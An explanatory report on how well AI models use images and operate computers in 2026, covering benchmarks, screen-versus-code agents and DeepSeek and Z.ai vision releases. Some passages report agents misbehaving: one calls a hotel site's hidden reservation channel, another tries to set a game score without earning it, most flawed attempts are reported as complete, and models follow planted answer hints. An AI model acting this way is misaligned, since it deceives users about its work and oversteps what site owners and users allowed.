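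One example suggests that the models did use the picture. Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking worked out from the diagram that a length was 2√3, checked the result by a second method, and then answered 6 because the professor had said so. Sánchez Villegas and colleagues note that text-only models are similarly susceptible to such hints. Hints placed inside the image generally worked about as well as hints in the text, and the subtle debugging line worked better in the image. The models seem to go wrong more because they readily follow whatever suggests an answer than because they favor text over images.

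A model's written reasoning doesn't reliably show whether its answer came from the text or the image. The researchers asked another model to read the reasoning and judge which source had been used. This judgment was hardest for reasoning-trained models, whose long explanations could seem based on the image when the hint had decided the answer. All the models in the main experiments were fairly small, so the size of these effects in the leading commercial models is unknown.

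### ARC-AGI as a visual test

The ARC-AGI puzzles look like tests of vision, but a program can write their coloured grids out as numbers. With 0 for black and 3 for green, a green diagonal line on a three-by-three grid becomes:

| | | |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |

Writing the grid as numbers loses nothing, whereas almost any written description of a photograph leaves something out. A text-only model can read the nine numbers and look for the rule that turns this grid into another. It still has to work out which cells are above one another, since it receives the rows in sequence, but it never has to decide where an object ends or what colour a shadow is. A high score on text grids therefore shows that a model can reason about arrangements, but not that it can see them.

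ARC-AGI-3, the newest version, replaces the fixed puzzles with games. Each game is new to the AI agent, and the score reflects how efficiently the agent works out the rules, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 99.9% for the new model, compared with 30.2% for Claude Opus 5. Vellum, citing the same table, reports 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous model. Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, said Astra used actions more efficiently than the human baseline on 96% of levels.

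OpenAI ran Astra in its own harness with two changed settings, which it says did not specifically target the test. Its announcement doesn't say whether Astra received the games as images or as grids of numbers. The rise from 7.8% to 99.9% is a large advance in learning unfamiliar rules, but we can't use it as evidence of better vision without knowing the input format.

### Which errors shrink as models improve

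General capability and performance on images have clearly risen together since 2025, and some visual errors have become rarer as a result. The link is clearest on academic questions. After reading the figure, a model often needs specialist knowledge and several steps of reasoning to answer correctly, so a model that improves at those will score higher on MMMU-Pro even if its perception stays the same. Li and colleagues gave many language models identical visual training and found similarly that better text scores predicted better average scores on images.

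The ranking on ordinary photographs follows general capability less closely. Anthropic called Claude Fable 5 the new state of the art for vision when it released the model. Fable 5 was close to the top of MMMU-Pro, but it came tenth on Roboflow's tasks, behind Gemini 3.5 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Pro, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. On the Intelligence Index, a combined score from Artificial Analysis, OpenAI's launch table lists Fable 5 at 62.1 and the newer Gemini 3.8 Flash at 58.7. With 67 tasks, chance could account for a few places in the ranking. Still, Fable 5's greater general capability gave it no obvious advantage at recognising and counting things.

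Between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, the ability to read sheet music went from nearly useless to fairly good, while the general score hardly changed. On a test of transcribing string quartets, where 1 is a perfect score, OpenAI reports 0.19 for Sol and 0.84 for Astra. Their scores on version 4.1.1 of the Intelligence Index were 60.9 and 61.2. The visual improvement seems to come from more visual training or better handling of fine detail, though OpenAI doesn't give the cause. The index also doesn't reflect everything that improved, since Astra raised OpenAI's score on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath Tier 4 from 83.0% to 97.6%.

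In November 2026, the leading models' ranking on images nearly matched their overall ranking. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) puts Claude Fable 5.2 first, followed by GPT-6.2 Astra, Gemini 4 Carbon at 60 and Claude Opus 5.5 at 59. Fable, Gemini and Opus finish in the same order on MKA. On VIALS-AA, however, the older GPT-6 Astra scored slightly higher than Opus 5.5, although its index score was lower, at about 57.

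The remaining errors mostly involve faint or crowded detail and precise location, such as mistaking a label's position for that of the thing it names. Models are also inconsistent, and one that reads an image correctly twice and wrongly the third time is unsafe to rely on in a laboratory. Stronger general reasoning can help with both problems by leading a model to enlarge the image or measure it with code. But reasoning can't recover detail that the image tokens don't contain, and Grok's 20 views of the gel suggest that it doesn't always help a model notice that it is looking at the wrong thing.

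## Computer use through the screen compared with code

A model that confuses a label with the thing it labels will misread a chart and, when using a computer, click in the wrong place. A model can describe a picture well and still click inaccurately, so developers train and test clicking separately. An AI agent, meaning a model that acts over many steps through a harness, often doesn't need to click, because a script can do much of the same work. Researchers can therefore approximate the test for the functional sense of "axis" by giving a model the same task once with the screen and once with code.

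### From an instruction to a click

Each training example for visual grounding consists of an instruction, a screenshot and a box marking the target, according to *Test-Time Reinforcement Learning for GUI Grounding via Region Consistency* (2025). (GUI stands for graphical user interface, the windows, menus and buttons of ordinary software.) The instruction may name a control or only state its purpose. *GUI-Actor* (2025) gives the example "switch to weekly view in the calendar", which doesn't describe how the button looks.

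In the simplest form of training, the model receives a screenshot as image tokens, followed by an instruction, and learns to write the coordinates of the middle of the target's bounding box as text. This suits clicking poorly because the number of wrong digits doesn't reflect how far a click misses. If the correct horizontal position is 512, then 513 and 912 each have one wrong digit, but 513 would still hit the button while 912 would land 400 pixels away. Reinforcement learning can avoid this problem by rewarding any point (x, y) inside the box, where x₁ ≤ x ≤ x₂ and y₁ ≤ y ≤ y₂.

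Small targets on large screens remain difficult. Suppose a screen is 3,840 pixels wide and the harness shrinks the screenshot to 1,280. Each pixel the model sees then spans three pixels of the real screen's width, and an icon 24 pixels wide becomes 8 pixels wide. If the model's point is 5 pixels to the side of the icon's centre, the harness multiplies the error by three and clicks 15 pixels away. The icon extends only 12 pixels from its centre, so the click misses. The model's point must be within 4 pixels of the centre on the shrunken image to hit the icon.

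Zooming splits the task into a rough search and a precise one. The model first picks a region of the shrunken screenshot, and the harness returns that region at full size, say 1,280 by 720 pixels. The model finds the icon at (u, v) in this view, and the harness adds the position of the region's top left corner, (a, b), to get the real target, (a + u, b + v). Because the region is at full size, a 5-pixel error in the view moves the click only 5 pixels on the real screen, so it still hits the icon.

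If the harness centres the region on the model's first guess, the whole icon will still be in view even if that guess is about 200 pixels off horizontally in the small image. The method also uses fewer tokens. With 32 × 32 pixel patches, the two images take 920 image tokens each (40 × 23), or 1,840 in all, compared with 8,160 for the full screen. But zooming takes an extra round, and if the first guess is in the wrong part of the screen, the model searches a region that doesn't contain the icon.

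ScreenSpot-Pro, the usual test of grounding on dense screens, has 1,581 tasks from 23 professional applications, including software for engineering design, video production and scientific analysis (*ScreenSpot-Pro*, 2025). *GUI-Spotlight* (2025) reports a score of 52.8% for a 7-billion-parameter model trained on only 18,500 examples to narrow its focus step by step. The same training raised the score of a general vision model with no prior training specific to interfaces by 11.9 points. These results date from October 2025 and come from small models. They show that a little targeted training can improve grounding substantially, but tests of complete tasks are a better guide to how accurately today's leading models click.

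### Practice on simulated computers

Agents also need to practise whole tasks, but doing so on real accounts is risky because a wrong click can delete a file or send an email. *「假电脑」教AI用电脑，出的题连GPT-6 Astra都做不对* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, describes WildAWM, a method that builds entire simulated computers for agents to practise on. WildAWM's developers work at Microsoft Research and three American universities.

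The developers created 36 fictional people, each with a job, contacts, favourite websites and plans for the coming days. A coding agent then filled each person's computer one day at a time with messages, records and files. By the last day, the average computer held more than 170,000 database records and about 50 local files.

Every task requires the agent to combine the screen, typed commands and direct connections to services such as email. In one task, a runner called Jordan wants a watch for a half marathon. The agent writes a short program to rank the candidates in Jordan's notes, then adds the top-ranked watch to the cart on a shopping site. The task describes the watch only by its appearance, as having a round black case and a grey pattern inside the strap, so the agent has to compare product photographs. Afterwards it updates a log and tells a friend.

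To filter out bad tasks, the developers had open-weight models attempt each one at least six times. They rejected tasks that no attempt solved, tasks that were too easy without hints, and tasks on which their automatic checks disagreed. They kept 341 of 2,551 drafts. Even GPT-6 Astra solved only about 60% of the validation tasks on its first try, and it failed 27.3% of them on all eight tries.

Two Qwen models trained only on these invented computers improved on all eight outside benchmarks, which covered web browsing, general assistance and desktop use. The training therefore carried over to software the models had not practised on. Every task mixed the screen with code, so we can't tell how much of the improvement was visual.

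### How much of OSWorld needs a screen

OSWorld has been the standard test of desktop use since April 2024. The agent receives a virtual computer running Linux and a task such as duplicating the last two slides of a presentation. When it finishes, a program checks only the final state of the machine, not the steps the agent took. XLANG Lab's *OSWorld* reports that at release, people completed 72.36% of the tasks and the best model 12.24%. By June 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 78.7%, Claude Opus 4.8 83.4% and Claude Fable 5 85.0%, according to a table in R&D World (2026).

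Most of the tasks take fewer than ten clicks or keystrokes, and the typical one took a person about two minutes. Epoch AI, which reviewed all 361 tasks in regular use, also found that many barely need the screen. About 15% need only a terminal, a window for typed commands. In another 30%, a model can replace much of the clicking with commands and scripts. One such task is to fill every blank cell in part of a spreadsheet with the value above it. The model has to look at the screen to find out which spreadsheet is open, but a few lines of Python can do the rest.

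Models with code tools scored considerably higher on the official leaderboard than those limited to the screen. Some models without code tools used code anyway. For example, Epoch AI observed Claude Sonnet 4 installing spreadsheet software for Python during a task. This may partly explain why OSWorld and VideoMME had opposite weights in Epoch AI's statistical analysis.

Scripts alone can't explain a score of 83%, though. A model that solved every task in both of those groups would score 45%. To reach 83%, it would need 38 of the remaining 55 percentage points, or about 69% of the tasks that depend more heavily on the screen. The rise from 12% must include a large improvement in operating graphical software.

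It is hard to say how much the models have improved, because the benchmark changed. XLANG Lab revised most of the instructions and checks in July 2025, and repairing a broken task raises scores even if models stay the same. About a tenth of the tasks still had serious errors when Epoch AI reviewed them.

Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, checked 57 OSWorld attempts that the benchmark had marked as failures. In eight, the agent had found a valid solution that the checking program rejected. Two more involved faulty tasks, including a request for the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery data. Together, these ten cases make up 17.5% of the failures checked. Dong and colleagues didn't check the attempts marked as successes, but Epoch AI found that some of the benchmark's checks were too lenient, such as one that accepts any reduction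 in zoom, however extreme. At scores above 80%, a gap of a point or two between models may reflect these faults more than differences in skill.

### Workflows of an hour or more

In June 2026 XLANG Lab and its collaborators released a much harder test with 108 workflows, which take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. In the example that opens *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), the agent has to submit an expense claim through an old company portal. It reads the rules in a PDF, finds receipts in an email account, matches them to bank charges and recovers an employee's details from an earlier report. A new email changes the task while the agent is working. The agent also has to notice an inconsistency and ask the user about it.

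Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 318 tool calls per workflow, compared with about 30 on the original benchmark. The best system in June, Claude Opus 4.8 with several actions allowed per step, completed 20.6% of the workflows. It cost about $72 per attempt, or roughly $350 for each workflow it completed. None of the models compared by workflow length completed a workflow longer than 163 minutes.

By August, people were quoting scores between 62% and 73% on OSWorld 2.0. The benchmark has two measures, which Epoch AI defines. Binary accuracy is the share of tasks in which every checkpoint passes. The partial score is the average share of checkpoints passed, with about 27 weighted checkpoints per task. *AI Agents Reach 73% on OSWorld 2.0 Benchmark* (Cross, 2026) compares partial scores for Simular's agent Sai, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but it misreads Sai's 73% as a success rate and says the agent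 could handle about three quarters of the tasks without human help. Sai completed only 28.25% of the tasks, according to the leaderboard kept by Steel.dev.

Together, the two measures also show how far an agent gets on tasks it doesn't finish. A completed task has a partial score of 100%, so if P is the average partial score and B is binary accuracy, the average on unfinished tasks is (P − B) / (1 − B). For Sai, that is (73.0 − 28.25) / 71.75, or about 62%. The last column below uses this formula. The Opus 5 figures come from *OSWorld 2.0*, a leaderboard run by Snorkel AI, one of the benchmark's partners.

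| System | Tasks completed | Partial score | Average on unfinished tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | 43% |
| Sai | 28.25% | 73.0% | 62% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 41.7% | 77.9% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 5, best listed run | 44.3% | 77.7% | 60% |

Fable 5.1 and Sai get equally far on the tasks they fail, but Fable 5.1 completes many more tasks. The first column matters most to someone who wants to hand over a whole job, because a person still has to finish a claim form that is 62% complete.

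Completion has roughly doubled since June, but these figures are not comparable enough to rank the models. The June and August releases of the benchmark differ in their tasks and grading. Anthropic modified both for its Fable 5.1 run, and OpenAI reported a partial score of 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra on a subset that works offline. Snorkel AI also lists a second run of Claude Opus 5 at the same effort setting, with a completion rate of 31.4%. The 13-point gap between the two runs is as large as the gap between Sai and Fable 5.1.

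Even the step limit can skew a comparison between models. Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026) collected figures in which Claude Opus 4.7's partial score rose from 20.3% with 150 steps to 49.1% with 500, while GPT-5.5's rose only from 46.7% to 49.5%. In those runs, Opus took one action per step but GPT-5.5 could take several, so GPT-5.5 could do far more in 150 steps. The difference at 150 steps therefore reflects the harness at least as much as the models.

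All the models in the original experiments observed the computer only through screenshots, but they could still use code by opening a terminal window on the screen and typing into it. Terminal commands made up about a quarter of all actions. GPT-5.5 spent 78% of its effort on code, files and direct requests to web services, while Claude Opus 4.7 spent 37% on these methods and 37% on working through the screen. GPT-5.5 did well on tasks with structured data but was weaker when a rule appeared only in the workflow shown on screen. These patterns come from one run per model, and the researchers caution against reading them as cause and effect.

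Some newer systems are designed to use both the screen and code. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) lets one part of a system click and type while another runs commands on the same machine, so its scores are only indirect evidence of how well it uses the screen.

### Office work from screenshots alone

Artificial Analysis' *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (December 8, 2026) came much closer to isolating screen use. It describes 52 tasks in the web versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint. The agents could take screenshots, click, type, scroll and switch tabs, but they had no access to the files, the accessibility tree or the text inside a document. Office draws much of its interface as a picture, so an agent couldn't read the spreadsheet from the page's source code either.

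In the study's example, the agent has to fill in the June total for a small list of supplies. It reads 130, 52 and 18, clicks the empty cell, types 200 and saves. A program that uses no AI then opens the saved file and checks that the cell shows 200 and the other cells are unchanged.

Artificial Analysis planned to publish a benchmark but could not find fair tasks hard enough to separate the top models on browser use. GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 98%, and GPT-6.1 Sol scored 97%.

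Nearly all the points these four models lost were on two tasks that involve following a drawn line. On the other 50 tasks, Opus scored 100%, Astra 99.9%, Terra 99.6% and Sol 99.5%. Opus lost about 2% of the points across all 52 tasks, or roughly one task's worth, so it must have earned only about half the points on the two line tasks. A model may therefore have trouble seeing where a line goes even if it operates a spreadsheet perfectly.

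Artificial Analysis then ran the same tasks without a browser. The models received the files and three tools, for running code, viewing an image and ending the task. The top models' scores rose by 2 to 3 points, to nearly perfect. Because Opus had already scored 100% on the other 50 tasks, its improvement must have come from the two with drawn lines. If those lines are Office shapes, the file stores their positions as numbers, and a script can follow them without the model having to see them.

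Code was also much cheaper.

| Model | Cost per attempt, browser | Cost per attempt, code |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Terra | $0.17 | $0.087 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $2.90 | $0.94 |

The gap was larger on longer tasks. Artificial Analysis built 25 banking tasks, with a median of ten source files per task and a limit of 350 to 900 turns. Using code instead of the browser cut the cost by about 80% for Terra and about 90% for a smaller model, GPT-6 Luna. A script can read all the files at once, while an agent using the browser has to open each file and scroll through it one screenful at a time, adding image tokens with every view.

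This comparison shows that working through the screen adds cost and a few errors when the files are available another way. It doesn't show what a text-only model could do, since the models with code tools could still view images.

Artificial Analysis audited seven models and found that misreading the screen caused between 48% and 100% of each model's lost points. Terra, Opus, Sol, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon lost no points to mistakes in clicking, typing or saving. In the list of supplies, a model that read 52 as 62 would enter a total of 210 in the right cell and save the file correctly, and nothing on the screen would look wrong.

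Models seldom reported such errors. In 349 (87%) of the 400 finished attempts that lost points, the model reported the work as done without mentioning any limitation, although the instructions told models to finish once they believed the work was complete. Most of these models probably failed to detect that they had misread something, so the figure is better evidence of poor checking than of dishonesty. Either way, users can't rely on an agent's statement that the work is complete to tell a perfect spreadsheet from one with a wrong number in it.

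Running the task again only partly solves the problem. For four of the models, including Terra and Haiku, between 29% and 54% of the losses were on items they got wrong in every attempt. Comparing several attempts would reveal occasional errors, but on these items every attempt might contain the same misreading. Reading the saved file with a script would be a better check, if the user can provide it.

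### Screenshots and accessibility trees

An accessibility tree is a middle option between the screen and code. The agent still works through the program's own buttons and menus, but it chooses them by name, so it can't make grounding errors.

The accessibility tree's quality depends on what the program's developer put into it. An icon with no written name may appear only as "button". The tree may also leave out a chart's shape, the colour that marks an overdue payment, or the fact that a pop-up covers the form. Dong and colleagues describe the two views of a web page as complementary. The page's underlying structure can show what a control does when the pixels don't, and a screenshot preserves visual relationships that the accessibility tree omits.

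The tree can also be much longer than a screenshot. If a spreadsheet shows 1,000 cells and each takes 15 tokens to describe, the tree would take 15,000 tokens, while a screenshot of 1,280 by 720 pixels takes 920. But the tree would give exact values, and a model might misread the screenshot, so the better choice depends on the job. For a form with six fields, the tree would be both shorter and more reliable.

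Direct comparisons are hard to interpret because an agent that does better with a tree than with screenshots may be weak at clicking, or the test may happen to use programs with well-labelled controls. The fairest test would give one model the same tasks with the tree alone, with screenshots alone and with both, on software that varies in how well its developers labelled it. The difference between the results with the tree alone and with both would show how much screenshots add. That difference can't be calculated from the December study, which withheld the tree from every browser run and compared screenshots with direct access to files.

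### The July argument and the December results

Steelman Labs' *Computer use is far from solved* (2026) argued the opposite in July. It cited the 20.6% score on OSWorld 2.0 and a 26.2% score on Agents' Last Exam, another test of long professional tasks. It argued that the main problem is that agents avoid the interface. To book a hotel suite, GPT-5.5 read the website's code, found the address where the site sends reservations and sent one there directly. Asked to combine two images in an editing program, it wrote a Python script instead. In a game-playing task, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to set the score to 150 without earning it.

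Steelman Labs thinks agents reverse engineer websites because they can't use an interface as well as a person can. Clicking is easier, so an agent that could do it properly would click and save its effort for the task. The company concludes that larger models and more tokens won't solve the problem, and proposes a separate fast component to handle the mouse and keyboard. It is developing such a system, so it has a commercial interest in that conclusion.

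The December results are hard to reconcile with this explanation. Artificial Analysis required agents to use the interface, and several did so without a serious mistake. They used the same loop of screenshots and actions that Steelman Labs considers a dead end. Avoiding the interface also looks reasonable on cost alone, since using code cost a third to half as much. But that comparison covered ordinary office files, which existing software libraries can read. Working out how an unfamiliar hotel website handles reservations might well cost more than clicking through it.

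*OSWorld 2.0* also reports that agents scored low even though they handled individual actions, such as clicking, well. They forgot requirements, missed new messages, guessed when they should have asked, and skipped the final check. Dong and colleagues likewise found that, across five benchmarks, poor planning and checking caused far more of the genuine failures than mistakes in carrying out an action. Finding things on the screen was the most common single activity in the OSWorld 2.0 runs, but it took up only 15.5% of the windows the researchers examined.

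Steelman Labs makes a stronger case about interfaces that change quickly. It cites WebGames, a set of simple browser tasks that need ordinary reaction times. People succeeded more than 95% of the time, and models did much worse. The December study doesn't test this, because a spreadsheet doesn't change while the model is processing. OSWorld 2.0 tests it in only six of its 108 workflows, where the screen keeps moving.

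The two publications also use the term "computer use" differently. The December tasks are short briefs in familiar software, which the leading models almost always complete. The longer workflows require an agent to do a morning's work unsupervised, and the best listed run failed more than half of them. Progress on these longer workflows has been quick. GPT-6.2 Astra achieved the top score of 47.5% on a newer version of Agents' Last Exam, though this can't be compared directly with July's 26.2% because the version changed. By late 2026, the claim that computer use is far from solved was still fair for long or fast-moving work, but mostly for reasons other than the one Steelman Labs emphasised.

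### Software that offers no other way in

If code is cheaper and more accurate, agents largely don't need the screen to work with files in common formats, which probably covers a good deal of office work. Even on Agents' Last Exam, which focuses on professional tasks, only 34% of the public tasks list graphical software as the main tool.

However, the comparison in the December study depended on the researchers handing over the files. An assistant filing an expense claim may have only a login to a portal. Some portals offer an API, a channel through which programs can exchange data with them, but many older ones don't, or their owners reserve it for approved partners. Calling a hidden channel, as GPT-5.5 did with the hotel, may skip warnings and checks that the company placed on the page, and may go beyond what the user or the company has allowed. Agents that read web pages on the screen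 can also encounter prompt injection, instructions planted to misdirect them, but so can agents that fetch the same pages with code.

A task can also require vision without requiring screen control. A text-only model with code tools could total the supplies, but it could not choose Jordan's watch, because the watch was described only by its appearance. A multimodal model could choose it by downloading the product photographs, without clicking anything. An agent without a usable accessibility tree needs both vision and accurate clicks to operate an old engineering program that accepts only mouse and keyboard input. Vision therefore extends what an AI system can do in more situations than screen control does.

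How much work falls into the last group will depend partly on software companies. WildAWM's simulated computers already include direct connections for email and other services, and a company that wants agents to use its product can build such a connection. An agent working for the company's customers must use whatever the company provides.

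## What developers release and what users pay for

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, was still launching text-only models in the summer of 2026 but withdrew them from its service within weeks. It tested one of them before and after adding image input, which provides a natural experiment on what vision adds to a strong text model. The episode is also relevant to whether developers compete on multimodal capability.

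### DeepSeek before and after images

DeepSeek opened the full release of V4-Flash to customers on July 31 and the larger V4-Pro on August 13, according to 智东西's *刚刚，DeepSeek-V4多模态模型开源* (2026). Neither model accepted images. On August 21, DeepSeek released V4-Flash-Vision-Exp, an experimental version of V4-Flash that did, and it published the weights ten days later. DeepSeek used late fusion, adding visual modules to V4-Flash's architecture and continuing training.

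*DeepSeek V4 Flash Vision Exp*, N8STORM's posted copy of DeepSeek's model card, compares the two versions with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. The first seven tests use only text.

| Test | Area | V4-Flash | With vision | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Command-line work | 82.7 | 83.9 | 85.0 |
| NL2Repo | Writing whole programs | 54.2 | 57.7 | 69.7 |
| CyberGym | Computer security | 76.7 | 75.3 | 78.3 |
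| DeepSWE | Software engineering | 54.4 | 59.3 | 58.0 |
| Toolathlon-Verified | Using tools | 70.3 | 75.9 | 76.2 |
| DSBench-Hard | Data science | 59.6 | 63.6 | 71.7 |
| AutomationBench | Automating workflows | 25.1 | 25.7 | 27.2 |
| ApexBench | Agent tasks with images | 26.2 (images ignored) | 36.5 | 39.4 |
| Agents' Last Exam | Long professional tasks | 25.2 (images ignored) | 27.3 | 25.7 |
| Chartography | Charts | – | 64.3 | 65.0 |
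| ZeroBench | Visual reasoning | – | 35.0 | 34.0 |

Scores rose on six of the seven text tests and fell on CyberGym, for an average gain of 2.6 points. In its release note, DeepSeek claims only that the new model matches the old one on text. That is sensible, because the new model also had further training, which could easily have added a few points on coding and tool use. To isolate the effect of images, DeepSeek would have had to train a third model on the same extra data with the images blanked out, as *More Than Seeing* did at a much smaller scale.

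The scores show that a model of about 305 billion parameters can gain image input without losing much of its skill at text. The small training experiments suggested the same. A developer can therefore add image input with little loss for customers who only want a coding model.

DeepSeek also ran its old model, which did not use the images, on two of the multimodal tests, and the results help show how much vision contributes. On Agents' Last Exam, the old model scored 25.2, half a point below Opus 4.8, which could process the images. DeepSeek's new model, which has vision, scored 2.1 points higher than the old one. That is less than the average gain on the text tests, so the extra training alone could account for it. On ApexBench, the gain was 10.3 points, nearly twice the largest gain on any text test, and some of that probably comes from using the images. Even there, the old model got 72%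 of the new model's score.

Against Opus 4.8, the new model finished ahead on two of the four multimodal tests and behind on two, never by more than three points. (Opus 4.8 was no longer Anthropic's strongest model, as Claude Fable 5 had come out in June.)

Two models sold as accepting images can differ greatly in what they can make out. DeepSeek charged V4-Flash's ordinary price for its first multimodal V4 model and billed each image as at most 384 tokens. To stay within that limit, the service shrinks large images to roughly the area of an 800-by-800 square, according to 华侨网's *DeepSeek-V4首款多模态模型权重开放，“睁眼”后追上Opus-4.8* (2026). A screen of 3,840 by 2,160 pixels would become about 1,067 by 600, and an icon 24 pixels wide would shrink to less than 7. GPT-6 Astra's "original" setting uses 8,160 tokens for the same screen, about 21 times as many.

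### From an add-on to native training

The experimental model lasted 20 days as a separate product. On September 10, DeepSeek (2026) retired it along with V4-Flash and replaced both with V4.1-Flash, which has native vision. Four days later, DeepSeek also began sending V4-Pro requests to V4.1-Flash and planned to do so until V4.1-Pro was ready.

The withdrawal of V4-Pro shows that DeepSeek saw no need to keep a separate text-only product, but not that customers had demanded vision or that DeepSeek had rejected text-only models in general. DeepSeek said it was phasing out V4-Pro because of performance, cost and speed, and it moved all customers off the model, including those who had no use for images. The older weights remain available.

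The technical report *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes training a model on images from the start. The training data contained 45 trillion tokens, with seven text-only tokens for every multimodal one, so about 5.6 trillion were multimodal, including the text that accompanies the images. That is roughly 75 times the largest amount of multimodal data in the experiments by Wu and colleagues, though the ratio of multimodal to text-only tokens, 0.14, is within the range they tested.

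DeepSeek found that its web crawler favoured pages that were mostly text, so it rebuilt its collection of pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. When it had copies of a document with and without pictures, it kept the one with pictures. It also added material for specific skills, including pointing at objects, reading text in images and matching pictures to the code that produces them, along with recorded sessions of computer use.

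V4.1-Flash is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only a few of the many parallel parts called experts. Training has to keep all the experts in use, which is harder when the data includes both text and images. If one expert received its fair share of text tokens but almost no image tokens, its total would look nearly normal because most of the data is text, and the imbalance would go unnoticed. DeepSeek therefore balances text and image tokens separately. According to vLLM's guide to running the model, *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash*, this keeps the two types of token from competing for the same experts.

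Other choices limited the extra engineering and computation that vision required. In each training step, the image encoder runs before and after the language model, so DeepSeek could keep the methods it already used to spread text training across many chips. The finished model uses 8 billion parameters for each token it reads and 16 billion for each token it writes. Images are only read, so each image token uses 8 billion. The encoder also groups pixels into blocks of 42 by 42, so an image of 1,344 by 1,344 pixels, about the largest it supports, becomes 32 × 32 = 1,024 tokens. An image that size has 2.8 times the pixel area that the experimental model allowed.

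Before it was trained as an agent, V4.1-Flash had about the same knowledge, reasoning and coding ability as V4-Pro, with a third of the parameters. DeepSeek also changed the architecture and improved the text data, so we can't attribute this to the images. The result does suggest that making an eighth of the training data multimodal didn't seriously harm a competitive text model.

DeepSeek reports that V4.1-Flash beats Moonshot's Kimi K3 at visual reasoning and at reading professional charts, but concedes that "a distinct overall performance gap remains" on visual tests between it and the largest closed models. It also reports that the model matches closed competitors on standard agent benchmarks. If both claims are right, DeepSeek has caught up on everyday coding and office work but not yet on vision.

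### The last text-only flagships

Z.ai, a Chinese developer also known as Zhipu, kept text and vision in separate models for longer. Its GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, accepts only text (Willison, 2026, *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM*). Z.ai sold a vision model, GLM-5V-Turbo, but did not release its weights. In a discussion reproduced as *GLM-5.2 is the new leading open weights model on Artificial Analysis*, Willison said the lack of image input surprised him. He called it "pretty uncommon these days", since the OpenAI, Anthropic and Gemini models all accept images.

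Despite lacking image support, GLM-5.2 led the open-weight models in the general ranking by Artificial Analysis (2026) that June. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* reports that it also came third overall on AA-Briefcase, a test of producing spreadsheets, presentations and memos, behind Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8. A model can make a presentation without seeing the slides by writing code that places the titles and charts.

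By August the best open-weight model on GDPval-AA v2, a head-to-head comparison on tasks from finance, law, healthcare and other professions, was multimodal. *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again* gives these ratings:

| Model | Image input | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | Yes | 1,685 |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | No | 1,558 |
| GLM-5.2 | No | 1,508 |

On the usual scale for such ratings, a lead of 127 points means winning about two thirds of comparisons. Kimi K3 was clearly ahead, but it differs from the other two in much more than vision, and the next two places went to models without vision.

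These rankings partly reflect what the tests measure. The Artificial Analysis leaderboard had only one multimodal benchmark when Zhu studied it, so a text-only model lost very little there for lacking image input. The rankings are good evidence that a developer could compete for coding and document work in mid-2026 without image input, but they don't show how many customers ruled out GLM-5.2 because they needed to send it photographs or scanned forms.

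Z.ai's own list of releases, *New Released*, shows how its approach changed. Of the 17 entries between July 2025 and August 2026, eight are language models and five are models that take images or operate a phone through its screen. The other four are for making pictures or video, recognising speech, and designing slides. (The list leaves out GLM-5V-Turbo.)

At first, Z.ai added vision in follow-up models. GLM-4.5V came two weeks after GLM-4.5, and GLM-4.6V ten weeks after GLM-4.6. In August 2026, eight days after releasing GLM-5.3 as a language model, Z.ai put what it calls native vision into GLM-5.3-Flash, an efficient model with 320 billion parameters. On November 23 it released GLM-5.4 in its main line, which TechNode's *Zhipu rolls out GLM-5.4 with vision and million-token context* (2026) lists with vision support.

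Both companies added vision to a "Flash" model before a flagship. They may have wanted to try it on a model that was cheaper to train. The choice also suits agents that take a screenshot after every few actions, because they read many image tokens and their owners will want those to be cheap.

The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), by Google DeepMind's Gemma Team, describes Google's latest open-weight models as natively multimodal at every size. The 12-billion-parameter version has no separate encoder and takes in raw image patches and 40-millisecond pieces of audio directly. Alibaba's Qwen family used to have separate text and vision models, such as Qwen2.5 and Qwen2.5-VL, much as Z.ai did.

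### Outsiders who added vision themselves

Outside developers sometimes add vision to a model. In *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 Vision*, they connected Kimi K3's image encoder to the text-only V4-Flash through an adapter, a small set of extra layers that lets the language model use the encoder's output. They left the language model unchanged, and requests without images bypass the new parts, so its text ability is the same as before by design.

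*DeepSeek V4 Flash Vision NVFP4* describes a similar addition that uses an encoder from an earlier Kimi model. Its developers froze both the encoder and the language model and trained only a small connector between them. They took the idea from the company Baseten, which had done the same for GLM-5.2.

The version with Kimi K3's encoder scored only 54.56% on MMMU, while leading models now score about 90% on the harder MMMU-Pro. Its makers present it as a starting point for more training. So image input has become easy to copy, at least for open-weight models, but good visual understanding still takes a lot of data. DeepSeek trained its own encoder on about 47 billion image-text pairs before joining it to V4.1-Flash.

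### Vision sold inside coding products

Z.ai introduced GLM-5.4 through its Coding Plan, a subscription for programmers. The company presents the model as the start of "pan-coding", in which code becomes the basis for many other kinds of work (罗, 2026, *智谱发布GLM-5.4，瞄准泛AI编程领域*). 罗's article covers the new architecture, the model's long thinking times, and larger allowances for subscribers, but doesn't mention vision. Z.ai also expects to release a flagship model of about 3 trillion parameters in December, roughly four times the size of its existing base model (吕, 2026, *智谱GLM-5.4上线，3万亿参数新模型有望下月推出*).

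DeepSeek's priorities look similar. Even in the model card for its first V4 model with vision, seven of the eleven tests involved no images. The announcement of V4.1-Flash mentions native vision in its opening lines but is mostly about speed, memory and price.

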